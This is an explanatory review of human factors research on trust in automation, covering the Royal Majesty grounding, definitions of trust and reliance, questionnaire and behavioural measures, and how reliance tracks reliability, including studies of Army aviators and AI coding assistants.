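# Trust in automation as belief in a system's outputs, and what richer forms of trust add

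## What do researchers mean by trust in automation?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems. Researchers ask when a system's operators believe its outputs, when they let it act for them, and whether they are right to do so. Much of the early work concerned cockpits, ships' bridges and industrial control rooms, and researchers later asked the same questions about AI.

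The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty shows what is at stake. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995, with an autopilot steering by positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes later, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and compass heading without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates, and nobody on the bridge noticed. Wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest, and at 22:25 the next day it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

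The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The GPS receiver had chirped for one second and displayed two small abbreviations, but it was in the chart room, behind the bridge console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plots could not reveal its error. Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, showed the correct position where the ship grounded.

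There was also visual and radar evidence that the ship was off course. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it probably came from a different buoy about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead.

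The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, along with inadequate training, flaws in the bridge system's design and the second officer's failure to act. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the shipping line added that the company had bought none of the training the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The investigators described the officers as "sailing the map display" and suggested that three and a half years of good service from the GPS may have persuaded them that they no longer needed a second source.

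### From belief to behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that includes the grounding among its opening examples, supplies one of the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most. It defines automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which includes autopilots and displays that pick out likely targets. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Under this definition, trust arises only when a person depends on the agent for something.

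Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. The operator (the person who uses or supervises the automation) lets it act or decide. Compliance is a related behaviour in which the operator acts because the automation has raised an alarm or made a recommendation. The Royal Majesty's officers relied on the GPS in an especially risky way, because they took the silence of an alarm as a sign that it was working. That alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the GPS had also switched to dead reckoning, both positions were calculated from the same speed and heading inputs, so the alarm had no discrepancy to detect.

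Lee and See connect trust with reliance using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, an operator in a processing plant may believe, from experience, training or hearsay, that an automatic pump controller keeps the flow steady. Because of that belief, the operator feels able to count on the controller, and this attitude is trust. The operator then decides to let the controller run the pump, which is an intention, and switches it on, which is reliance.

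Whether trust leads operators to intend to rely on automation also depends on their workload, the risk they perceive, the effort of setting the automation up, and their confidence in doing the job by hand. Self-confidence seems to matter a good deal. In one study of a vehicle navigation aid that Lee and See describe, the system's errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Curious operators sometimes accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. Operators who intend to use the automation can still fail to do so because they have no time to engage it or because somebody has configured it wrongly.

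An operator may trust a system without relying on it, or doubt it but rely on it anyway for lack of the time or skill to do the work unaided. This is why Lee and See insist on distinguishing trust from reliance. A researcher who records only whether people switch the automation on will mistake the effect of a heavy workload for trust, which is one reason to also ask operators directly, usually by questionnaire.

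Reliance also affects the beliefs at the start of the chain, because an operator who relies on a system can watch it work. Some kinds of automation are hard to observe without relying on them. An operator can learn little about a pump controller that stays switched off, for example, so distrust of it may persist just because the operator sees nothing to correct it. By contrast, an operator can check a display that highlights targets against the raw picture without depending on it.

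The other much-cited definition of trust comes from management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. This is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, illustrate the difference with a driver who expresses a trusting attitude by saying that a navigation system can be trusted to find the best route in rush hour, but shows a different intention by taking the usual road. They reconcile the two definitions by proposing that people weigh the attitude, which they call perceived trustworthiness, against the perceived risk of the situation when deciding whether to trust. On this account,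 proponents of the two definitions agree about most of the psychology but differ over which part of it to call trust.

### Well-placed and misplaced trust

More trust is not always better. Lee and See use three terms to describe how well an operator's trust fits the automation. The best known is calibration, the match between trust and what the automation can do. Trust is poorly calibrated when it exceeds the system's capabilities (overtrust) or falls short of them (distrust).

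Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose an operator uses several systems. The worst is right half the time and the best is nearly always right, but the operator rates trust in all of them between 60 and 65 out of 100. The average rating might be about right, but the operator trusts good systems barely more than bad ones.

Specificity has two forms. Functional specificity is high when an operator's trust applies to particular components and modes, not just to the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. Both seem to have been low for the Royal Majesty's officers. They trusted the navigation system as a single thing, although one of its modes was far less accurate than the other. Their trust also reflected the system's record over years, but they needed to know its condition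 that afternoon.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the resulting failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or can bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take over as it flew the plane into the ground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also describe a third failure, abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

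Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which designers cause when they ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present on one check in 1,000, and a detector always catches it but also goes off on one healthy check in 100. In 1,000 checks, the detector will give one true alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarms will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss the fault.

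Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good decisions. Wisniewski and colleagues object to definitions of appropriate trust that compare only a system's actual and perceived trustworthiness. A driver may judge a navigation system accurately and still be wrong to follow it because they underrate their own knowledge of the roads. The decision to use a system should be judged by whether it was the better choice given the alternatives. A bad outcome does not prove misuse, since it can be sensible to rely on automation knowing that it will sometimes be wrong.

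### What trust rests on

The engineer Thomas Sheridan was among the first to apply the word "trust" to machines. From the 1970s he argued that trust might mediate between people and automation much as it does between one person and another. An early paper of his on military command and control proposed seven attributes of trust, which he revisited in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019). Five belong to the automation: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, and making clear what it will do next. The other two, familiarity and dependence, belong to the user. Muir (1987) drew on the psychology of close relationships to argue that trust in automation develops in stages like those between partners, from predictability through dependability to faith. Later experiments, including Muir's own, found that faith can come first, for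 instance when operators have read what a system is for but have not yet seen it run. The field still has no agreed definition of trust, as Sheridan notes.

Most discussion of why people trust now uses two sets of three terms. In the first, which concerns trust between people, Mayer and colleagues argue that one person trusts another based on the other's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is the set of skills that makes someone effective in a particular domain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and benevolence is goodwill towards the truster apart from any self-interested motive.

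The second set concerns machines, and Lee and See take it from earlier work by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as intended. Lee and See match each term to one in the first set, but they acknowledge that the last match is difficult because automation has no intentions of its own.

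Mayer and colleagues also explain why predictability alone is not enough for trust, at least between people. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

### Trust in the narrow sense

Operators often need to believe only that a system's outputs are correct, that it has no serious bugs, and that nobody has compromised it. A bug is an unintentional fault. A system is compromised when someone hostile to the operator deliberately alters or takes over the system or its data. Trust based only on these beliefs is narrow trust. This breakdown is a way of organising the literature, not a standard definition.

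The closest official term is *software assurance*, from software engineering. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines it as the level of confidence that software functions as intended and is free of vulnerabilities, whether intentional or not. The match is imperfect, because a vulnerability is not the same as a bug and the entry is not specifically about operators. But the entry makes the same distinction between accidental and deliberate faults.

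The three beliefs overlap, since a bug or an intrusion matters to the operator mostly because it can make the outputs wrong. But one belief can be true while another is false. The Royal Majesty's navigation had served well for years, so the officers had good evidence for the first belief, that its outputs were correct. The second, that it had no bugs, was false the whole time. The receiver marked its dead-reckoning data as invalid and the autopilot did not check for the mark, a mismatch that neither manufacturer intended and that did no harm until a cable failed. A record of correct outputs is evidence about the conditions in which the system has already run, but beliefs about bugs and compromise also cover conditions it has yet to meet. As for the third belief, nothing in the NTSB's account points to tampering.

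Writing on military AI offers a clear example of narrow trust. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines trust as a human's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks and goals. Reliable conclusions are simply correct outputs, and the definition does not mention motives or principles. The paper treats bugs and compromise as reasons that confidence might be mistaken. It warns that machine learning systems are brittle in unfamiliar situations and that an adversary can corrupt their training data or trick them. In one case, changes too small for the human eye to see led an algorithm to mistake an image of a turtle for a gun.

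Yet Konaev and colleagues also note in the same paper that the US military wants intelligent machines as partners and not only as tools. They ask what it would take for service members to trust these machines as they now trust their fellow soldiers, sailors, airmen and Marines. A soldier's trust in a comrade presumably includes both confidence that the comrade is competent and the expectation that the comrade will not abandon the soldier under fire. Confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable does not obviously cover that expectation.

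## How is trust measured, and does it predict reliance?

The simplest way to find out whether operators trust a system is to ask them. Researchers most often do this with the Trust in Automation Scale, a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Other researchers record what operators do, for instance how long they leave the automation switched on. The two kinds of measure often disagree, although they should agree at least roughly if trust guides reliance, as Lee and See argue.

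### Where the 12 statements came from

Earlier questionnaires took their items from theories of trust. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, wanted items based on data about what people mean by "trust". They collected words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires and asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English which ones related to trust. They dropped unrelated and ambiguous words and added some from the students' own descriptions of trust, which left 96. Then 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, some thinking of automated systems, some of other people, and some of trust in general.

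The researchers kept 30 of the most strongly rated words. Another 30 participants each rated how similar the words were in all 435 possible pairs. The researchers then used a statistical method called cluster analysis to group the words rated as similar, and wrote one statement for each of 12 groups. For example, deception, lie, falsity, betray, misleading, phony and cheat became "The system is deceptive". The group behind "The system is reliable" was odder, and included friendship and love as well as reliability and honesty.

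Nobody in these experiments rated an actual system. Each participant in the comparison step considered only one kind of trust, so the groups for automated systems reflect the judgments of ten people. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and wrote that it still needed validating. Reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales later found that the scale's development met 6 of the 13 criteria on their checklist. They objected that the paper never defines trust and that participants judged single words, while the finished items are sentences.

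The statements cover several different beliefs. The grouping below is one way to sort them and does not come from the scale's developers.

| What the statement is about | Statements |
|---|---|
| Correct performance | The system is dependable; it is reliable |
| Safety | Its actions will cause harm; it provides security |
| Honesty and principles | It is deceptive; it is underhanded; it has integrity |
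| Several of these at once | The respondent is suspicious of its intent, action or output |
| Overall attitude | The respondent is confident in it; is wary of it; can trust it |
| Acquaintance | The respondent is familiar with it |

No statement mentions bugs or tampering. An operator who thought someone had hacked the system could report this through the item on suspicion, but an operator who only expected wrong outputs might give that item the same rating. A low total score can therefore show that an operator lacks narrow trust, but not which of its three beliefs the operator has given up. The items on honesty also measure something broader than narrow trust, closer to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity.

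### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension, so a single score can cover both. They based this on a correlation of about −0.95 between words' trust ratings and their distrust ratings. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls, and 0 means they show neither pattern.) But this finding is about words, and it does not rule out that an operator can find a navigation aid dependable and still be wary of it.

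McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, recruited two online samples of 270 people in the United States. Each participant read a short description of one AI application and then filled in a trust scale. The applications were a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan and, depending on the sample, a medical diagnosis app or a flight-booking app. Half the descriptions were positive and half were negative. They described the system's performance in the first sample and its integrity in the second, meaning roughly whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. In both samples, scores were about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the positive descriptions.

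McGrath and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for sets of items whose ratings rise and fall together. They found two correlated sets, or factors, one made up of statements about distrust and the other of statements about trust. The item on wariness fell between the two in the first sample but fitted better with distrust in the second. Since the 12 items as a whole still had good internal consistency, McGrath and colleagues concluded that the scale is suitable for measuring trust in a range of AI systems.

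Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, reached a firmer conclusion with people who had worked with a system. They analysed 503 questionnaires from 91 people in six US Army Research Laboratory studies, in which participants and an autonomous agent identified targets in a simulated environment. They found the same two factors. With the distrust ratings reversed so that a high number meant little distrust, the factors correlated at 0.56, or at 0.69 when each person counted only once. People who trusted the agent more usually distrusted it less, but the relationship was much weaker than the −0.95 correlation between words would suggest. Wright and colleagues recommend considering the two scores separately.

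They may even have understated the separation between trust and distrust. Before the analysis, they removed questionnaires with contradictory answers, meaning those in which most of the distrust items had the same rating as most of the trust items. This excludes careless respondents, but it would also exclude anyone who sincerely both trusted and distrusted the agent.

Wright and colleagues also looked at 20 people from one of the studies who had rated how reliable the agent seemed. Trust scores followed perceived reliability in all four conditions, but distrust scores clearly did so in only one. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, but we would expect this result if distrust were partly about something other than errors.

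The two factors may instead reflect how the items are worded. All the distrust statements, and none of the others, are unfavourable to the system. People may respond differently to unfavourable wording regardless of content, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The item "The system has integrity" offers a rough check. If the factors separated honesty from competence, this item should group with the one about deception. In the Army data, however, it correlates at 0.80 with "The system is reliable" and at only 0.37 with the reversed deception item. Respondents might have read "integrity" in the engineering sense of being intact, or they might have responded mostly to the favourable tone. Either way, the distrust score is not a clean measure of suspected dishonesty.

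McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item short form that covers only confidence, reliability and trust. It has no item on honesty, but in a further sample of 180 people it distinguished an assistant with high integrity from one with low integrity, as the full scale did. Unfair conduct apparently lowers ratings of a system's reliability too. This effect is convenient for a researcher who wants a quick overall measure, but it makes the reasons for low trust harder to identify.

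Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original version of the scale skews towards positive ratings, so a score above the midpoint may be weak evidence of trust. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, object that the scale does not reflect any theory of trust. They wrote new items for performance, process and purpose, the three grounds for trust that Lee and See distinguish. Ratings separated into three dimensions among people who had used a system, but only two among people who had not. Some of the distinctions theorists draw may appear in ratings only after operators have used a system.

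### Measuring behaviour instead

Researchers usually have to give questionnaires at the end of a task, because filling them in interrupts the work, but they can record behaviour throughout. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists five behavioural measures that an earlier review recommended for aviation medicine.

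| Measure | What the researcher records |
|---|---|
| Reliance | The operator does not try to override the automation, even when it makes mistakes |
| Compliance | The operator follows the automation's recommendation |
| Delegation | The operator hands over a task that they could do by hand |
| Intervention | The operator overrides the automation or takes manual control, even when it is right |
| Response time | How long the operator takes to act after a prompt or alert |

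Readers comparing studies need to check what "reliance" and "compliance" mean in each one. In research on alarms, reliance means trusting that nothing is wrong while the alarm is silent, as the Royal Majesty's officers did, and compliance means responding when it sounds. The two behaviours can change independently. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that missed dangers tend to reduce reliance, while false alarms tend to reduce compliance.

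When operators can switch the automation on and off, "reliance" and "compliance" mean something else. In their own experiment, Ranes and colleagues measured reliance as how long the automation was on, which differs even from the definition in their list. They counted switching the automation on after a prompt as compliance, and switching it on unprompted as delegation. By this measure, a pilot who never engages the autopilot does not rely on it, even if the pilot never doubts a silent warning system. Patton avoids the problem by using "dependence" for all these behaviours.

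Behavioural measures can also mislead. A researcher may count an operator's agreement with a recommendation as compliance, even if the operator checked the evidence and reached the same answer independently.

### Seventeen aviators

Ranes and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory collected both kinds of measure from each of 17 Army aviators. The aviators, 16 of them men, had an average age of 39 and about 2,200 flight hours each. In a computer simulation, they had to monitor a system, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any of these jobs to the automation at any time, and the program prompted them to do so when their performance fell below a threshold.

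Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. The automation was about 70% reliable in two trials and about 90% reliable in the other two, in random order. Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. They rated their workload during the trials and filled in the scale by Jian and colleagues after each one.

Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust automation gave higher ratings on the scale, although the result only just reached statistical significance. Neither measure predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they followed prompts. The difference between 70% and 90% reliability had no detectable effect on use either. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both levels good enough. Five minutes may also have been too short for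 them to notice the difference.

The kind of job mattered much more. Each of the 17 aviators could delegate each job in four trials, making 68 occasions per job. They delegated resource management on 59 of these occasions and tracking on 51, but communications on only 25 and system monitoring on 24. Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. The automation's total time in use was more strongly associated with switching it on unprompted than with following a prompt.

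The automation was useful in that task scores rose by about one point with each increase of 10 percentage points in the time it was on, although the aviators did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a "belief-behavior gap" and that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict what aviators will do.

In a simple comparison between 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation between trust and use were 0.3, a study this small would miss it about four times out of five. Each aviator rated the automation four times, which helps somewhat, but their general tendency to trust was measured only once. The null result is therefore compatible with either no link or a moderate one. It does count against the idea that trust ratings are a close substitute for observing use, since the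 effect of the kind of job was large enough to be obvious in the same sample.

### What other studies find

Patton pooled published correlations between people's self-reported trust and how much they depended on the automation. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average of 0.15. At that average, differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in dependence. A study would need about 350 participants to have a good chance of detecting such a weak link, so Ranes and colleagues' result is not surprising.

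Small samples also explain some of the spread. The 0.71 comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six people, and another correlation in the same paper, also from six people, was −0.16. One of the largest studies in Patton's table, with 360 participants, found correlations of 0.30 for a less automated aid and 0.09 for a more automated one. Trust was somewhat more closely related to where people looked. In three eye-tracking studies, people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less, with an average correlation of −0.31.

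Some researchers do find a clear link between trust and use. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot as it collected objects from grocery shelves. The supervisor could let the robot work alone, which earned three points if it succeeded and lost four if it failed, or step in, which earned nothing. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each supervisor's trust was a hidden state, either high or low, that changed with experience of the robot. In the fitted model, most participants were more likely to step in when their trust was low, especially when obstacles made the object hard to reach.

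The model infers trust from the supervisors' interventions, so a link between the two is to be expected. The match between its estimates and the trust that participants reported is stronger evidence. This result and Patton's average may both be right, because Patton's correlations compare people with one another, whereas the robot study follows changes in the same person. An operator may use a system less after losing some trust in it, even if operators who trust it more do not use it more overall.

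McGrath and colleagues appear to have found a far stronger relationship. Trust scores, together with demographic details, general tendencies to trust and the version of the description participants read, accounted for more than 70% of the differences in whether people intended to use the AI application. But participants had only read about the system, and they stated their intentions right after rating their trust. In Lee and See's chain, this is evidence only about the step from attitude to intention. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions and recommend further studies that measure behaviour.

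### Trust minus self-confidence

One reason trust alone predicts so little may be that operators compare the automation with themselves. After studying how operators responded to faults in a system with both automatic and manual control, Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that the choice between the two depends on operators' trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the system manually. In a follow-up experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, published in 1994, they found that operators generally used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when their self-confidence was higher.

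To see why this matters for measurement, suppose four operators rate their trust and self-confidence out of 10, and each follows Lee and Moray's rule exactly.

| Operator | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | +2 | Automatic |
| B | 8 | 9 | −1 | Manual |
| C | 4 | 2 | +2 | Automatic |
| D | 4 | 6 | −2 | Manual |

The two operators who choose the automation have an average trust rating of 6, and so do the two who choose manual control. A researcher who measured only trust would find zero correlation between trust and use, even though trust minus self-confidence predicts every choice. If operator B performed poorly under manual control and lost two points of self-confidence, the difference would become +1 and B would switch to the automation without trusting it any more.

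Patton tested the idea in three experiments. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it also did not change their self-confidence. In a second experiment, participants detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Use was again associated with the difference between trust and self-confidence, and it differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment with the same ship task, use also depended on how heavy the workload felt.

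In the second experiment Patton collected the ratings only at the end, so it is hard to tell whether trust led to reliance or the reverse. People may come to trust a system because they have been relying on it. Patton notes that Sheridan similarly argued in an early paper that we want to trust the things we depend on.

Ranes and colleagues did not ask the aviators how confident they were in doing each job by hand, so their study cannot show whether trust would have predicted use after controlling for self-confidence.

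### Trust in AI coding assistants

The gap between trust and use also matters for AI assistants that write code, because vendors can easily record how often developers accept a suggestion. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises researchers who treat a high acceptance rate as trust. Some of the criticised work has co-authors at companies with a commercial interest in wider use of these tools.

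Baltes and colleagues searched 2,670 papers published from 2022 to 2024 in leading software engineering conferences and journals. Of these, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined it, and one used an established model, that of Lee and See. These figures describe the whole field, because the search was not limited to papers on AI assistants. Baltes and colleagues also found that researchers in human-computer interaction and information systems more often build on established models.

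Their main objection is that acceptance, like reliance, is not the same as trust. A developer may accept a suggestion because a deadline is close, and many developers use AI assistants whose accuracy they distrust. Acceptance rates also cannot show whether trust is well calibrated. A developer who accepts code with a security flaw may never find out, because the flaw often causes problems later and for somebody else, such as a reviewer or the security team.

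Developers may also accept code because they expect automated tests and human reviewers to catch any mistakes. In that case they trust the checks more than the assistant. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering", because weak trust in the code turns into stronger trust in the process around it. Someone who sees only the acceptance rate can't distinguish this from trust in the assistant.

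They do not reject behavioural data altogether. Acceptance rates may be a reasonable proxy for trust when researchers compare, for example, two ways of presenting the same suggestions to similar developers. Deadlines and tests would then affect both groups about equally, so a difference in acceptance would be more likely to reflect trust, though it would not show whether the code deserved that trust.

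## How closely does reliance follow reliability?

Whether a system deserves trust depends largely on its reliability, the share of cases in which it is correct. People usually place more trust in more reliable automation. Their reliance on it follows reliability less closely, and even trust can stay flat or fall as a system improves.

### Reliability as a cause of trust

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Hancock and colleagues published one on trust in robots in 2011. Averaged over every factor they examined, trust differed between experimental conditions by 0.71 standard deviations, and the correlation between a factor and trust was 0.26. A difference that large means that about three quarters of the people in the more trusting group would trust the robot more than the average person in the other group does.

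Those figures are not specific to reliability. But Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) recount in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* that the robot's performance, which includes its reliability, had a stronger effect than the user's personality and experience, the robot's other attributes or the surroundings. Schaefer and colleagues extended the analysis to other kinds of automation in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), using 164 comparisons from 30 studies. The automation's capability and behaviour again mattered more than users' demographics. Users' feelings about the automation, such as their confidence in it, had effects of similar size, but this is not very informative because confidence in a system is so close to trust.

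*Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Kaplan and colleagues, pooled 65 articles and found that reliability predicted trust in AI. Humanlike features also predicted trust, and some of the factors the paper identified have no bearing on performance. The literature is growing quickly, and a later meta-analysis in Yu's *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (2025) draws on 104 articles and 592 effect sizes.

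*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how people's trust in an automated aid varied with its reliability. In the experiment, 75 people saw a series of pictures and then took a memory test of 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen. For each pair, they chose a picture, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. After the last pair, average trust was 57 among people whose aid was 70% reliable, 74 with an 80% aid and 82 with a 90% aid. Ratings varied most among people with the 70% aid, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

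A gap of the same size, between 70% and 90%, had almost no effect on trust among the drone operators that Wilson and colleagues tested. In a one-hour simulated mission, 22 US Army operators received alerts about possible armoured vehicles and had to verify each one. The alerts were 90% correct for half the operators and 70% correct for the other half. The two groups scored nearly the same on two trust questionnaires, including the scale by Jian and colleagues. Operators with the better system rated it as more consistent and said they were more willing to believe it over themselves when uncertain, but answers to individual questions are weak evidence when scores on the full questionnaires barely differ.

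This null result is also weak evidence that reliability doesn't matter. The pandemic kept the researchers from recruiting the 34 operators they had planned. With 11 people in each group, a study would detect a true difference of 0.71 standard deviations only about one time in three. The operators may also have been unable to tell which kind of system they had. In ten alerts, a 70% system has about a 15% chance of getting nine or more right. The aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study may have had the same difficulty.

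Most of the operators had just finished a duty day of more than 12 hours, and the difference in trust appeared largest among the most tired operators. Wilson and colleagues suggest that fatigue makes people more sensitive to a system's accuracy, but this analysis splits only 22 people into six groups.

### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

Researchers often cite 70% as the minimum useful reliability for automation, a figure from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments. Yang and colleagues summarise the synthesis as showing that automation improves performance above this level and may harm it below. On that basis, they chose aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable for their own experiment.

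Later evidence fits a threshold in this region but does not locate it precisely. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people decided whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid. Aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved their decisions, but a 60% reliable aid did not. These results fit a threshold of 65% or 80% equally well. They also show only that an unreliable aid failed to help, which is a weaker finding than that it made decisions worse.

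One figure also probably can't suit every task. If an operator always follows an aid, it helps only when it is more accurate than the operator. A 65% accurate aid would then help an operator who is 55% accurate, but an 80% accurate aid would hurt one who is 90% accurate. An operator who knew exactly how much weight to give the aid would lose only time and attention to a poor one. The 70% figure therefore describes how people have typically used aids in experiments, and is a rough warning sign for designers.

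Ideally, an operator weights an aid's answer in proportion to the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the aid's reliability. This assumes that the two possible answers are equally likely to be correct, and that the aid errs equally often in either direction and independently of the operator. The logarithm is 0.41 for a 60% aid, 1.73 for an 85% aid and 3.18 for a 96% aid, so the 96% aid deserves nearly eight times the weight of the 60% aid.

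People in the signal-detection experiment tended to underuse their aids. Their use of the 60% aid was still close to ideal, because that aid deserved little weight anyway. With the more reliable aids they made better decisions but fell much further short of what they could have achieved, which is the irony the paper's title refers to.

### Why false alarms and misses change behaviour differently

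Two warning systems can be equally reliable and still call for opposite behaviour. Suppose each makes 200 checks, 40 of which involve a real danger.

| | System with false alarms | System with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers detected | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| False alarms | 20 | 0 |
| Correct overall | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Danger is real when the alarm sounds | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
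| All is well when the alarm is silent | 140 of 140 (100%) | 160 of 180 (89%) |

When a system often gives false alarms but rarely misses a problem, an operator can safely attend to other work during silence but has reason to check each alarm before acting. When a system often misses problems but rarely gives false alarms, the operator should act on every alarm at once but keep watching between alarms. This explains why, as Patton notes, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance.

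Trust ratings can fail to distinguish a system prone to false alarms from one prone to misses. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people used an automated target recognition system with either a low or a high false-alarm rate but the same overall reliability. The researchers expected less trust at the high rate, since false alarms are more noticeable than misses, but found no difference. Telling participants the false-alarm rate raised their trust overall. A single trust rating may therefore be a poor guide to whether an operator will respond to alarms, keep watch when there are none, or both.

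All the errors in Wilson and colleagues' drone experiment were false alarms, so the less reliable system should mainly have reduced compliance. But the operators had orders to verify every alert, so their behaviour could not differ much between systems.

Dependence can also grow with practice, even when the automation doesn't improve. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 people track a moving target while an imperfect aid helped them detect threats. As participants gained experience, their compliance, reliance and scores all increased. A researcher who observes only the first few minutes may therefore underestimate how much people will come to depend on an aid.

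### How trust moves from one trial to the next

Because Yang and colleagues asked for a trust rating after every pair of pictures, they could measure how much each success or failure changed the rating.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
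| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell by about 4.3 points on average after a failure and rose by about 1.6 after a success, so it took nearly three successes to make up for one failure. A success raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. A failure lowered trust less when the participant ignored the bad advice and still got the right answer, even though the advice was just as bad.

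Much of this asymmetry may be a reasonable response to surprise, although researchers often describe it as a bias towards negative events. If someone thinks an aid is 70% reliable and moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each result, a failure moves it 2.3 times as far as a success, because the failure is 70 points from the estimate and the success only 30. In the experiment, the ratio was about 2.7 and average trust at the end was about 70. If trust ratings behave like estimates of reliability, bias explains little of the asymmetry.

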